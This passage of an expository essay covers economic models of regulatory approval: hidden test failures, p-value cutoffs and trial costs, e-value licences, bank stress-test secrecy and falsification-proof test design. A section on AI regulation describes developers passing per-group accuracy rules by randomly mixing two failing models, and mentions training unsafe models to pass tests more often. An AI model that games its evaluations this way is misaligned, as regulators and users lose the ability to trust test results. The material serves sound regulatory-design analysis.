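| 20 | 64% | Nearly 100% | 0.70 |

If the regulator knows that the firm made five or more tries, it refuses approval. If it assumes the firm made only one, it puts the probability that the product is safe at 0.96 and approves it, however many tries the firm really made. Under this assumption, the regulator would gain 0.36 per product on average if every firm really made one try. If every firm secretly made 20, it would lose 1.71 per product on average, because it would approve nearly two thirds of the unsafe products.

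If the regulator knows the number of tries and the firm can prove each pass, the firm can't hide its failures. A safe product passes about 18 of 20 tries and an unsafe one about one. If a firm shows only one pass, the regulator can infer from the unravelling argument that the other 19 tries were failures. Twenty tries are then much more informative than one. Similarly, in Henry and Ottaviani's model, it doesn't matter if only the firm sees the results, as long as it can prove them and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. The regulator can learn the number of tries from a public register if firms must enter each test before they know the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the major medical journals require this for randomised trials.

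### When known selection helps

A regulator may know how many tests a firm ran but see only the best result, much as an examiner may let a candidate choose one question out of five to answer. This selection makes a good result weaker evidence of safety but a poor result stronger evidence against it, so it can help the regulator overall.

If only 50 per cent of safe products and 1 per cent of unsafe ones pass a harder test on a single try, the regulator gains an average of 0.26 per product. If each firm has three tries and reports only the best result, 87.5 per cent of safe products and 3 per cent of unsafe ones pass, and the regulator's gain rises to 0.42. With the easier test in the table, by contrast, moving from one try to two reduces the gain from 0.36 to 0.24.

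In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) work out when an evaluator benefits from selection they know about, if test results are scores. They compare an evaluator who sees the best of *k* scores with one who sees a single score chosen at random. In the simplest version, a score is the product's true quality plus random noise. If the noise is at most ε with probability *F*(ε), then the largest of *k* noise terms is at most ε with probability *F*(ε)ᵏ.

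The best score is on average too high, but an evaluator who knows *k* can correct for that. What matters is whether the best scores are more or less spread out than single scores. The condition depends on how log(−log *F*(ε)) changes with ε:

- If its graph bends downwards (is concave), a larger *k* always helps the evaluator.
- If its graph bends upwards (is convex), a larger *k* always harms the evaluator.
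- If its graph is a straight line, *k* makes no difference.

Known selection helps when very large positive errors are rare enough, because the best scores then bunch together and indicate quality more clearly. When large positive errors are common, the best score often comes from an unusually lucky try.

The straight line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which *F*(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)). Raising this to the power *k* gives the same curve moved to the right by log *k*. Showing the best of 20 therefore adds 3.0 to every score, and the evaluator can correct for this by subtracting 3.0.

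Normally distributed noise meets the condition for selection to help. If a single score has a standard deviation of 1, the best of five has a standard deviation of about 0.67 and the best of 20 about 0.53. Exponential noise, which has a thicker upper tail, meets the condition for harm, and the standard deviation rises to about 1.21 for the best of five and 1.26 for the best of 20. With normal noise, an evaluator who saw the best of an unlimited number of scores would learn the true quality exactly, but with exponential noise some uncertainty would always remain.

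Di Tillio and colleagues have a more general condition for evaluators who see several of the best scores, or for scores that are not simply quality plus noise. It uses *f*(*x*|θ), the probability density of a score *x* for a product of quality θ, and *F*(*x*|θ), the probability of a score no higher than *x*. Known selection helps if, for every pair of qualities θ′ > θ, the ratio

[*f*(*x*|θ′) / *F*(*x*|θ′)] / [*f*(*x*|θ) / *F*(*x*|θ)]

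rises with *x*. It harms if the ratio falls with *x*, provided that the highest possible score does not depend on quality.

These results compare the best score with one random score. Seeing all *k* scores is never worse than seeing only the best, so the results don't justify letting firms hide data that the regulator could get at no cost. The results also hold only if the regulator knows *k*. With normal noise, a regulator that mistakes the best of 20 scores for a single try overestimates quality by 1.87 standard deviations on average.

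### When the regulator cannot count the tries

If the regulator can't find out how many times the firm ran a test and each run is free, a pass proves nothing, because any firm can repeat the test until it passes. If runs cost money, a pass can still be informative, because passing costs an unsafe firm more. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator in this position, facing a firm that can hide failures but cannot fake successes, so the firm reports only how many successes it has.

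The average cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by the chance of passing. Suppose a try costs 0.02 and approval is worth 1. With the pass rates from the table of tries, a success costs a safe firm 0.022 on average and an unsafe firm 0.40. If the regulator demands three successes, a safe firm expects to pay 0.07 and goes ahead. An unsafe firm would expect to pay 1.20, which is more than approval is worth, so it doesn't start testing.

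But firms also differ in their testing costs and in how much they would earn from approval. If an unsafe firm could run each try for 0.001, perhaps through simulations, three successes would cost it only 0.06, and it would behave like a safe firm with ordinary costs. In Malladi's model, all firms with the same ratio of benefit from approval to cost per success choose the same amount of evidence. The regulator can therefore sort firms by this ratio but cannot tell safe firms from unsafe ones that share it.

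Malladi's regulator also has no prior, meaning that it knows which types of firm are possible but not how likely they are. It expects critics to judge its decision once the product's quality becomes public. It therefore tries to minimize its worst possible mistake. Suppose it knows only that a product will produce either a gain of 1 or a loss of 9. Full approval risks a mistake of 9, and refusal risks a mistake of 1. If it approves the product for one tenth of the market, the mistake is 0.9 either way. This is a loss of 0.1 × 9 if the product is bad, or a missed gain of 0.9 × 1 if it is good.

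When firms can also submit evidence, the amount of approval may rise gradually with the number of successes. Malladi's example is self-driving cars whose makers can hide trips on which the software made errors. With a single cut-off between no approval and full approval, the regulator could allow an unsafe car that is cheap to test onto every road, or keep a safe car that is expensive to test off all of them. Allowing cars with intermediate evidence into only some districts makes the worst mistake smaller.

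If critics also blame the regulator for the cost of testing, the regulator may even grant partial approval to firms with no evidence. Malladi suggests this as one explanation for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try new products on a limited scale. The conclusions depend heavily on the regulator's fear of criticism. A regulator that had a prior and cared only about average benefit would have no reason, before any evidence arrived, to prefer partial approval to full approval or rejection.

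### Inspecting the tests that a firm keeps to itself

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) shows that trying to avoid these problems by inspecting everything the firm has done can backfire, even if inspection is free. The paper considers a bank that builds models of its own risks and decides which ones to show the regulator. The bank also uses the models to make investment decisions, so it has a reason to want accurate ones.

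In their example, a bank can invest 1 in a project that returns 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. There are four equally likely states of the world. The bank's owners sometimes gain from a project that is bad overall, because lenders bear part of any loss.

| State | Chance of success | Overall gain from investing | Gain to the bank's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.2 | 0.22 |
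| 3 | 40% | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in state 4, while the owners also want to invest in state 2. The bank can build a detailed model, which identifies the state exactly, or a rough one, which shows only whether the state is 1. The regulator allows investment if it expects an overall gain.

If the regulator inspects everything, the bank builds only the rough model. When that model rules out state 1, the average overall gain across the other three states is slightly positive, so the regulator allows the investment. The bank then invests in states 2, 3 and 4, and its owners gain 0.185 on average. With the detailed model, the bank could have invested only in state 4, and its owners would have gained 0.15.

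If the regulator promises not to inspect, the bank builds both a rough model and a detailed one. It shows the regulator the rough model and uses the detailed one to avoid state 3, where its owners would lose money too. The average overall gain is 0.10, compared with 0.05 under full inspection.

Full inspection works better if the bank has less debt. If it owes 0.8 instead of 1, its owners bear more of the losses and gain more from accurate information, so they build the detailed model even though the regulator will see it. The bank then invests only in state 4, and the average overall gain rises to 0.15, the highest possible.

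Leitner and Yilmaz find that full inspection is best when the bank's own gain from more information is either very high or very low. A bank with a high gain builds good models anyway. When the gain is low, the regulator could get better models only by inspecting so rarely that it would learn little from them. In between, the regulator does best to inspect only some of the time. Punishing a bank for knowingly making a bad investment can, like inspection, discourage it from building a detailed model, because without one it wouldn't know the investment was bad.

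They suggest that the analysis also applies to drug companies, with the severity of side effects as the state of the world. How well it applies depends on what the company would do with results it kept to itself. The bank's hidden model is useful to the regulator only because the bank sometimes decides against an investment that the regulator has allowed. A drug company might drop an approved product if its own tests pointed to side effects that would lead to expensive lawsuits. In the running example, though, the firm gains from approval whether or not its product is safe, so it would sell the product whatever its hidden tests showed.

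The case for looking away also assumes that the regulator can't commit to an approval rule. If it could commit to refusing every bank that had not built and shown the detailed model, the bank would build it, since it would gain 0.15 instead of nothing. The bank would then invest only in state 4, even with the higher debt.

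## When the decision to apply reveals the firm's type

A regulator knows which firms have applied before it sees any test results. A firm that doubts its product is safe has less reason to pay for a test than a confident one. If the doubtful firms don't apply, the regulator can consider each applicant's product more likely to be safe.

Whether a company seeks approval for a drug it knows is ineffective depends on how much the trial costs and how much approval is worth. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million. Effective drugs pass it 80 per cent of the time and ineffective ones 5 per cent. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to earn 0.05 × 100 = $5 million, less than the trial costs, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug is effective. If approval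 is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to earn $50 million and applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the trial and the standard for passing are the same.

### The price of a false hope

In the general version of this game, the regulator publicly commits to a cutoff *t*. The firm decides whether to pay *C* for a test that produces a p-value. If the p-value is no higher than *t*, the regulator approves the product and the firm receives *R*.

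A p-value is the probability that a bad product would do at least as well in the test as this one did. A bad product is one the regulator would not want to approve, because it is unsafe or doesn't work. If only one bad product in 50 would do at least as well, the p-value is 0.02. If the regulator approves products with p-values of *t* or less, a bad product therefore passes with probability *t*. The p-value is not the probability that the product is bad, which also depends on what firms choose to submit.

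A firm that is sure its product is bad expects to earn *t* × *R* and pays *C*, so it applies when

*t* > *C*/*R*.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) derives this condition and uses it to explain why regulators rely on fixed cutoffs. Suppose a regulator has no prior and wants to guarantee that it avoids a loss on average. If firms applied regardless of their chances, the regulator would have to refuse everything. Because firms respond to the cutoff, it can set *t* just below *C*/*R*, deter every firm that knows its product is bad, and still approve good products.

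This rule is cautious. A regulator with a prior would choose a somewhat looser cutoff, accepting a few slightly bad products so that good ones pass more often. Tetenov defends the caution by arguing that anyone can think up thousands of bad proposals, while good ones are scarce. A regulator also never sees the proposals that its current rule deters, so it can't easily count them.

If every attempt costs *C*, a bad firm gains nothing by trying again, because each attempt loses money on average. But if a firm pays *C* once and can win ten separate approvals worth *R* each, it expects to earn 10 × *t* × *R* from bad products, so the cutoff *t* has to fall to *C*/(10*R*). *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, finds that this kind of correction is right when research costs are fixed, and that no correction is needed when costs rise in proportion to the number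 of hypotheses.

Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates *C*/*R* for an average late-stage drug trial at $119.2 million / $802 million, or 14.9 per cent. The best-selling tenth of drugs earn about 5.5 times as much as the average, which lowers the ratio to 2.7 per cent. These figures are rough because *R* should be what a company would earn from an ineffective drug that was approved, but Tetenov had to use the average profit on approved drugs, itself inferred from research spending.

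On these numbers, a single test at the conventional 5 per cent level is much stricter than necessary for an average drug. Tetenov notes that a regulator tied to conventional levels can change firms' costs and rewards instead, and gives the example of the US Orphan Drug Act, which tried to cut trial costs and raise rewards for drugs that treat rare conditions.

### Firms that are unsure of their product

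Most firms are unsure whether their product is good or bad. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) gives an example with two types of firm. One firm in ten is confident and sees a 30 per cent chance that its product is bad. The other nine are doubtful and see an 80 per cent chance. A test costs 10 and approval brings 25, so *C*/*R* is 0.4.

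A firm that puts the chance of a bad product at *q* expects to pass with probability

*q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *g*,

where *g* is the chance that a good product passes at that cutoff. It applies if the result is at least 0.4. In the weaker-signal version of the example, good products score on average only one standard deviation higher than bad ones. At a cutoff of 0.16 a good product passes about half the time, which gives a confident firm 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.40, just enough to make applying worthwhile. A doubtful firm's chance is only 0.23, and it doesn't reach 0.40 until the cutoff is about 0.32.

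The last two columns of the table follow from these figures.

| Cutoff | Who applies | Belief that an applicant's product is good | Share of approvals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Nobody | No applicants | No approvals |
| 0.20 | Confident firms | 0.70 | 13% |
| 0.30 | Confident firms | 0.70 | 16% |
| 0.35 | Both types | 0.25 | 59% |

An application is informative only when the cutoff is between about 0.16 and 0.32. A quarter of all products are good, and in that range an application raises the regulator's belief that the product is good from 0.25 to 0.70 before any testing. Above 0.32, firms with good and bad products are equally likely to apply, so an application leaves that belief at 0.25. As the cutoff passes 0.32, the share of approvals that go to bad products jumps from about 16 to 58 per cent. Almost all of the increase comes from the change in who applies, since a bad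 product, once submitted, is hardly more likely to pass than before.

A better test widens the informative range. If good products score two standard deviations higher than bad ones, confident firms apply from a cutoff of about 0.03 and doubtful firms only from about 0.27.

Lower rewards for bad products have a similar effect. Suppose a bad product that is approved earns its maker 10 instead of 25, perhaps because customers abandon it. Doubtful firms then apply only once the cutoff reaches about 0.67, while confident ones still apply from about 0.18. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, in which a good product earns 100, cutting the reward for a bad one from 50 to 25 deters doubtful firms much more than cutting it from 100 to 75.

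### A limit on false approvals

A regulator usually doesn't know how confident its applicants are. It can still limit the share of approvals that are false, because a firm that applies must expect to pass with probability at least *C*/*R*. The chance that its product is bad and passes anyway is *q* × *t*, which can't exceed *t*. Dividing one by the other, the share of approvals that are false is at most

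*tR*/*C*.

Bates and three co-authors proved this bound in 2023. Shi and colleagues tighten it by noting that an applicant's *q* can't be too high either. Even if good products always passed, the firm would apply only if *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) were at least *C*/*R*, so *q* is at most (*R* − *C*)/(*R* − *tR*). The bound becomes

(*tR*/*C*) × (*R* − *C*)/(*R* − *tR*).

With *C* = 10, *R* = 25 and a cutoff of 0.1, the first bound is 25 per cent. The second is about 17 per cent, because no applicant can have a *q* above two thirds. Both hold for any test with these costs and rewards, but they do not predict the actual share. In the weaker-signal example, no firm applies at a cutoff of 0.1. At 0.2, confident firms apply and the actual share is 13 per cent, compared with bounds of 50 and 37.5 per cent. The bounds are higher because they have to hold even for the worst possible mix of applicants.

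The regulator in the running example approves at a belief of 0.9, so it can tolerate one false approval in ten. To guarantee that limit with the tighter bound, it would need a cutoff of about 0.06, far below the *C*/*R* of 0.4. Tetenov's cutoff is looser because it only has to deter firms that know their product is bad. Tetenov also shows that *C*/*R* can be enough when firms are unsure, but in a model where approving a slightly bad product does only slight harm. In the model of Shi and colleagues, every bad product does the same harm, and the regulator has to be stricter.

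All of this assumes that firms judge their own products accurately. Overconfident firms apply with products that are worse than they believe, and false approvals can then exceed the bound.

Shi and colleagues apply a version of the bound to three simplified routes to FDA approval. They assume that trials cost $200 million, that an ineffective drug earns $800 million if approved, and that companies are indifferent to risk.

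| Requirement | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Limit on false approvals if an effective drug earns $1 billion | Limit if it earns $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both with p below 0.05 | 0.0625% | 0.25% | 13.5% |
| One trial with p below 0.01 | 0.5% | 2% | 56% |
| Two trials, either with p below 0.05 | 5% | 20% | 94% |

When an effective drug could earn $50 billion, a company may pay for trials even if it thinks success very unlikely, so its application is weak evidence that the drug works. Companies that dislike risk need better odds. If they are highly risk-averse, the limit falls from 13.5 per cent to 5.1 per cent. Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA might consider a looser standard for less lucrative drugs.

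### Good products that never arrive

A strict cutoff also deters firms with good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies this in a model where each firm knows its product's quality and chooses how large a trial to run. A trial has a fixed cost and a cost per participant. A larger trial helps a firm show that a good product is better than existing ones. It doesn't help if the product is bad, so a firm that applies with a bad product runs the smallest trial allowed.

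At any cutoff, only firms above some level of quality apply, and that level falls as the cutoff loosens. At one critical cutoff, it equals the quality of existing products, which is the line between good and bad. If the cutoff is stricter than this, no firm with a bad product applies, but some firms with good products stay out too. If it is looser, every firm with a good product applies, and so do some firms with bad ones.

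A regulator therefore gains nothing by setting the cutoff below the critical value, because no false approvals remain to prevent. The critical value is the cost of the cheapest trial divided by *R*, a form of *C*/*R*. A product that is only as good as existing ones passes with probability *t* however large the trial, so its maker would run the cheapest trial and break even when *t* equals this value.

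The regulator can easily misread its own records after it loosens a very strict cutoff. Firms with slightly good products, which used to stay away, now apply and often fail. The regulator can therefore reject a larger share of the good products submitted to it, even though a smaller share of all good products misses approval.

Hossain and colleagues find that the critical cutoff roughly matches the conventional 0.05 for cancer drugs, cardiovascular drugs and vaccines with typical revenue for their category. But for a cancer drug with revenue of $5 billion, the critical cutoff is between 0.1 and 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.05 would keep out some effective drugs.

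This is weak support for the model. The comparison uses rough public figures rather than individual approval decisions, and for cancer drugs, fixed costs range from $150 million to $1 billion and revenue from $1.5 billion to $50 billion. Ranges that wide are compatible with many cutoffs. The FDA also commonly asks for two successful trials. By Shi and colleagues' figure, an ineffective drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts, far less often than once in 20.

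### When to apply

Firms also choose when to apply, and Carpenter and Ting treat this timing as a signal in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). An invented example shows how timing can separate firms with good products from firms with bad ones. A product has passed one trial, and its maker can apply now or first run a second trial at a cost of 2. Approval is worth 10, and the regulator approves any product that passes both trials. Good products pass the second trial 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 to a firm with a good product and 0.15 × 10 − 2 = −0.5 to a firm with a bad one.

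If the regulator approved half of all early applications, applying early would be worth 5 to either type of firm. Firms with good products would wait, and firms with bad ones would apply at once. The regulator should then treat an early application as a sign of a bad product and refuse it, which would leave firms with bad products no reason to apply at all. If the regulator approved more than 70 per cent of early applications, every firm would apply early and the regulator would learn nothing from the timing.

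An early application can be a good sign. When delay gives firms time to prepare a bad product for a known test, firms with good products may apply first.

### Rewards that grow with the evidence

With a single cutoff, a firm that barely passes earns as much as one with overwhelming evidence. Bates and colleagues propose a menu of licences instead. The firm picks a licence before the test, and that licence caps the firm's earnings for each possible result. A regulator might enforce the cap by limiting how widely the firm can sell. The menu deters firms that know their product is bad if none of its licences is worth more than *C* to them on average.

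Bates and colleagues show that a licence deters bad firms exactly when it equals *C* multiplied by an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad.

The likelihood ratio is one example. If good products pass a test 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent, a pass scores 6, as before, and a fail scores 0.10 / 0.85, or about 0.12. A bad product's average score is 0.15 × 6 + 0.85 × 0.12 = 1. If the test costs 10, the firm may earn up to 60 after a pass and about 1.2 after a fail. A firm with a bad product expects to earn 10, just enough to cover the test, and a firm with a good product expects about 54.

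To design these licences, the regulator needs to know what the test costs and have the power to limit a firm's earnings. It doesn't need a prior or any knowledge of how firms feel about risk. Risk aversion makes the gamble even less attractive to a bad firm, though it may also keep away some firms with good products.

E-values also help when firms choose when to stop. In this example, allowing a second try under an ordinary cutoff would raise a bad product's chance of passing from 15 to 28 per cent. Multiplying the scores from each try removes the advantage of retrying. A bad firm that passes on the first try can stop with a score of 6, but if it fails first and then passes, its combined score is only about 0.7. Its average score under this plan is still 1.

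*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) proves the general result for a reward that the firm collects when it stops. A bad firm has no profitable stopping plan if and only if the reward divided by *C* is an e-process, which is a running score whose average for a bad product is at most 1 under any stopping plan.

The regulator can also reward the firm in stages, for example by opening a small part of the market first. It can't take these rewards back if later results are poor. However, a bad product's score has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching *a*, so a firm with a bad product receives at most *r*/*a* on average from a reward of *r* at that level. The regulator can promise any set of rewards for which the *r*/*a* values add up to no more than *C*. With *C* = 10, it could give 2 when the score reaches 2, another 4 at a score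 of 4 and another 64 at a score of 8, since 2/2 + 4/4 + 64/8 = 10. It could also give 16, 4 and 8 at the same levels. The second plan gives firms more at a score of 2, but a firm that reaches 8 collects 28 in total instead of 70.

Chugg and colleagues assume that the firm pays once at the start and that further testing is free, but in Henry and Ottaviani's model, research costs build up and firms give up early. The score also has to include every result, so the method doesn't work if a firm can hide its failures.

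### Requirements that no licence can enforce

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply licences of this kind to AI services that a regulator can test only from outside. They ask when the regulator can sort firms perfectly, so that every compliant firm gains by applying and no other firm does.

The answer depends on what they call a service's evidence distribution, which is how often the service produces each possible result on the regulator's test. Perfect sorting is possible if and only if the distributions that break the rule form a closed, convex set. Convex means a random mixture of two distributions that break the rule also breaks it. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so a service exactly at the limit counts as breaking the rule.

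Suppose a rule demands more than 75 per cent accuracy for each of two equally large groups of users. One model is right 95 per cent of the time for the first group and 65 per cent for the second. Another has the reverse figures, so both fail. If a firm answers each query with one of the two models, chosen at random, its answers are right 80 per cent of the time for each group, and it passes without improving either model.

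The regulator can't close this gap by redesigning the licence. To keep out both failing models, it must make every licence worth no more than *C* to either of them. A licence's value to a mixture of the two models is the average of its values to each, so it is also worth no more than *C* to the mixture. This keeps the mixture out, but it also keeps out an honest firm whose single model is right 80 per cent of the time for both groups, because the two services produce identical evidence.

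Whether the mixture is a trick depends on the rule's purpose. Each group does get 80 per cent accuracy. But the firm is now selling two models with serious blind spots, which the rule may have been meant to keep off the market.

This problem is common with checklists. The services that fail a given requirement may form a convex set, but a service is non-compliant if it fails any requirement, and the union of these sets usually isn't convex. In the example, accuracy for each group is one requirement.

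Singh and colleagues suggest treating every mixture of non-compliant services as non-compliant too. Here the regulator would refuse any service with an average accuracy of 87.5 per cent or less, since a firm could reach that figure by mixing a model that scores 100 for one group and 75 for the other with a model that does the reverse. Every approved service would then satisfy both requirements, but the regulator would also refuse a model with 85 per cent accuracy for both groups, which satisfies them too. The regulator could instead set a threshold for a single average and enforce it through licences, but a threshold of 80 would admit a model that scores 100 for one group and 65 for the other.

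They also tested their licences on image classifiers that tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of water birds appeared against water, so an ordinary model often relied on the background. The regulator defined non-compliance as a convex set built from the ordinary model and random guessing. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a model trained to depend less on the background eventually earned the full 250, while the ordinary model never earned back the fee.

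### AI models that earn far more than their tests cost

Suppose that testing an AI model costs its developer $20 million and releasing it brings in $5 billion. All figures in this example are invented. *C*/*R* is then 0.004, so a developer that knows its model is unsafe will apply if unsafe models pass at least 0.4 per cent of the time. If they pass 5 per cent of the time, it expects to gain 0.05 × 5,000 − 20 = $230 million. The bound *tR*/*C* is 1,250 per cent, which is above 100 per cent and so sets no limit. Developers of every type apply, so the regulator learns almost nothing from an application.

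Raising the cost for everyone would restore the deterrent but also shut out small developers. The table compares a higher fee with three measures that mainly affect unsafe models. Safe models pass the test 90 per cent of the time, and the small developer would earn $200 million from release. A developer pays for the second test only if its model passes the first.

| Rule | Large developer, unsafe model | Large developer, safe model | Small developer, safe model |
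|---|---|---|---|
| One test | +230 | +4,480 | +160 |
| Extra fee of $240 million | −10 | +4,240 | −80 |
| Deposit of $250 million, lost on failing | −7.5 | +4,455 | +135 |
| Revenue capped at $300 million | −5 | +250 | +160 |
| Second, independent test | −8.5 | +4,012 | +124 |

*Expected gain from applying, in millions of dollars.*

The deposit works because unsafe models fail the test much more often than safe ones, so their developers expect to lose nearly all of it. The cap hurts large developers with safe models the most, but it could be temporary. The regulator could raise it as evidence comes in, as with milestone payments. A second test lowers an unsafe model's chance of passing from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, provided that passing the first test doesn't make it more likely to pass the second. Penalties for false reports would also fall mainly on developers of unsafe models.

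All three measures in the table depend on unsafe models usually failing. If a developer could train an unsafe model to pass half the time, the deposit would have to be nearly $5 billion to deter it, and the revenue cap would have to be below $40 million. A second test would still leave the model a one-in-four chance of approval, worth $1.25 billion.

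## Whether to publish the approval threshold and the test

A firm that knows the test in advance can often arrange to pass without making its product any safer. But if the test is secret, the firm can't tell how much safety work would be enough, so it may do less of it or never apply.

Bank regulators have argued over this trade-off since they began running stress tests after the financial crisis of 2008. A stress test uses models to project how much capital a bank would have left in a severe downturn. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, recount the debate in the United States. The Federal Reserve at first published only a broad description of its models. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned that full disclosure would let banks tune their portfolios to the models and take risks that the models captured badly. Banks complained that they could prepare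 as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly, at great cost. In 2019 the Fed began to publish some equations and to show how its models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it held back the full models. European regulators disclose their methods in much more detail, according to Zhao (2023), in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*.

### A secret model with a known pass mark

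Leitner and Williams consider a bank that chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator's model produces only a rough forecast of that value. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but the regulator wants it to choose that asset only if the crisis value is high enough. A bank with the safe asset always passes the regulator's test, while a bank with the risky asset passes only if the forecast reaches a pass mark, which the bank knows. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and bears a cost *c*.

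The regulator decides whether to tell the bank the forecast before the bank invests. If *u* is the bank's gain from holding the risky asset and *p* is its chance of passing, it invests when *p* × *u* is at least (1 − *p*) × *c*, or

*p* ≥ *c* / (*u* + *c*).

If the regulator reveals the forecast, *p* is either 1 or 0. The bank invests whenever the forecast is good enough, even if it knows the asset would collapse in a crisis. If the regulator keeps the forecast secret, the bank has to estimate its chances from what it knows about the asset. Better assets are more likely to get good forecasts, so only banks with good enough assets invest.

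In an invented example, half of all risky assets are good and half are bad. The model gives a good asset a high forecast 60 per cent of the time, a middle one 30 per cent and a low one 10 per cent. For a bad asset, the figures are 10, 30 and 60 per cent. Society gains 1 from a good investment and loses 2 from a bad one. Whichever kind the bank invests in, it gains 1 if it passes the test and loses 2 if it fails, so it invests only if its chance of passing is at least two thirds.

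| Forecasts that pass | Is the forecast revealed? | Who invests | Society's average gain per bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only | Yes | Any bank with a high forecast | 0.20 |
| High only | No | Nobody | 0 |
| Middle or high | Yes | Any bank with a middle or high forecast | 0.05 |
| Middle or high | No | Banks with good assets | 0.45 |

If the law fixes the strict pass mark, the regulator should reveal the forecast. If the forecast is secret, even a bank with a good asset has only a 60 per cent chance of passing, so it doesn't invest and society loses a useful investment. If the regulator can lower the mark, secrecy is better. A bank with a good asset then has a 90 per cent chance of passing and invests, while a bank with a bad asset has a 40 per cent chance and still doesn't invest.

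Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure when the regulator can set the pass mark freely. Disclosure has an advantage only where secrecy makes banks too cautious, and the regulator can correct that by making the test easier. An easier test also lets more investments through, which helps because banks that fear failing have already avoided the worst ones.

This cure works only if one mark suits every bank. Suppose half the banks lose only 0.1 if they fail and the other half lose 20. The first group invests whenever its chance of passing is at least 9 per cent, so it invests even in bad assets under either mark. The second group needs a 95 per cent chance and never invests. The best secret test now gives society 0.10 per bank, compared with 0.20 from revealing the forecast and passing only high forecasts. A regulator whose applicants range from start-ups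 to very large companies could easily face differences like this.

Failed tests may also harm the public, for instance by causing a panic. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2018), an earlier draft, includes this cost. If banks know the forecast, no bank invests and then fails the test. Under secrecy, in the table's best case, 5 per cent of banks invest and then fail because their good assets get low forecasts. Secrecy would lose its advantage if each of these failures cost society more than 5.

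### Revealing part of the forecast

A regulator can also reveal only some forecasts. Suppose a bank loses 0.6 if it fails, so it invests if its chance of passing is at least 37.5 per cent. Under secrecy, the easier mark no longer works, because a bank with a bad asset has a 40 per cent chance of passing, which is enough for it to invest. The regulator has to use the strict mark, which keeps out bad assets but also rejects 40 per cent of good ones. Society then gains 0.30 per bank.

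The regulator does better by keeping the easier mark and telling the bank whether its forecast is high. After a high forecast, every bank invests, including those with bad assets. After any other forecast, a bank with a bad asset has only a one-in-three chance of passing, so it does not invest, while a bank with a good asset has a three-in-four chance and does. Society's gain rises to 0.35. Partial disclosure allows some gaming, but it lets the regulator pass good investments that the strict secret test would have rejected.

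In effect, the regulator advises banks as well as vetoing their plans. It publicly clears the assets that its model rates most highly and says nothing about the rest. The advice works only if the regulator commits to giving it honestly. When the forecast is high, the regulator would rather tell the bank that it isn't, because then only banks with good assets would invest. Leitner and Williams think a regulator can credibly commit to this for an annual test.

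They also see a danger in publishing results for hypothetical portfolios, as the Fed does. Banks know how the model will treat these portfolios, so too many banks may buy similar assets and suffer losses at the same time. Published examples of acceptable safety measures could create a similar risk, because if every firm copies the same example, every product will share its flaws.

### Telling firms what the regulator knows before they report

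The bank in Leitner and Williams's model decides what to buy, whereas Zhao's bank already owns an asset and decides what to report about it. The bank knows whether the asset's fundamentals are strong or weak, and the regulator has information about the economy from its models. The bank wants to keep the asset either way, but the regulator wants it to keep the asset only if the fundamentals are strong. The bank can manipulate its report at a cost, and it passes if the report reaches a threshold that the regulator sets.

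Zhao finds that the regulator should tell the bank what its models show when the two kinds of error, passing a weak asset and failing a strong one, are about equally harmful. Moving the pass mark would then only replace one error with an equally harmful one, so the regulator hardly adjusts it when reports become less reliable. How much the bank manipulates therefore depends on what a weak asset would earn. A bank that knows the economy is in poor shape expects a weak asset to earn little, so it manipulates less. Disclosure therefore reduces manipulation in a poor economy, when a weak asset does the most harm.

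If one error is much worse than the other, the regulator should keep the results secret. In this case, the regulator adjusts the pass mark to avoid the worse error, so manipulation raises the chance of passing more in some economic conditions than in others. A bank that knew the conditions would manipulate most when manipulation was most effective. In the running example, a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, which points towards secrecy.

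The regulator in Zhao's model also needs to commit to a disclosure policy in advance. Once it has its results, it always prefers to reveal them, because doing so reduces manipulation given current conditions. But always revealing them leaves it worse off on average. Zhao also finds that the case for disclosure can be stronger when banks choose their investments.

### Tests designed for firms that cheat

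Some firms falsify what the test measures, as carmakers did when they programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test for a regulator that expects falsification but cannot observe it. The test sets a higher standard than the regulator needs, so that even firms with compliant products have to falsify to reach it. It also sometimes approves non-compliant products, which gives their makers less reason to falsify.

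An invented example shows why both parts help. On a scale up to 100, safe products score 60 and unsafe ones 50. A firm can add points at a cost of 0.018 each, and approval is worth 1 to the firm. The prior probability that a product is safe is 0.95, and the regulator gains 1 from approving a safe product and loses 9 from approving an unsafe one.

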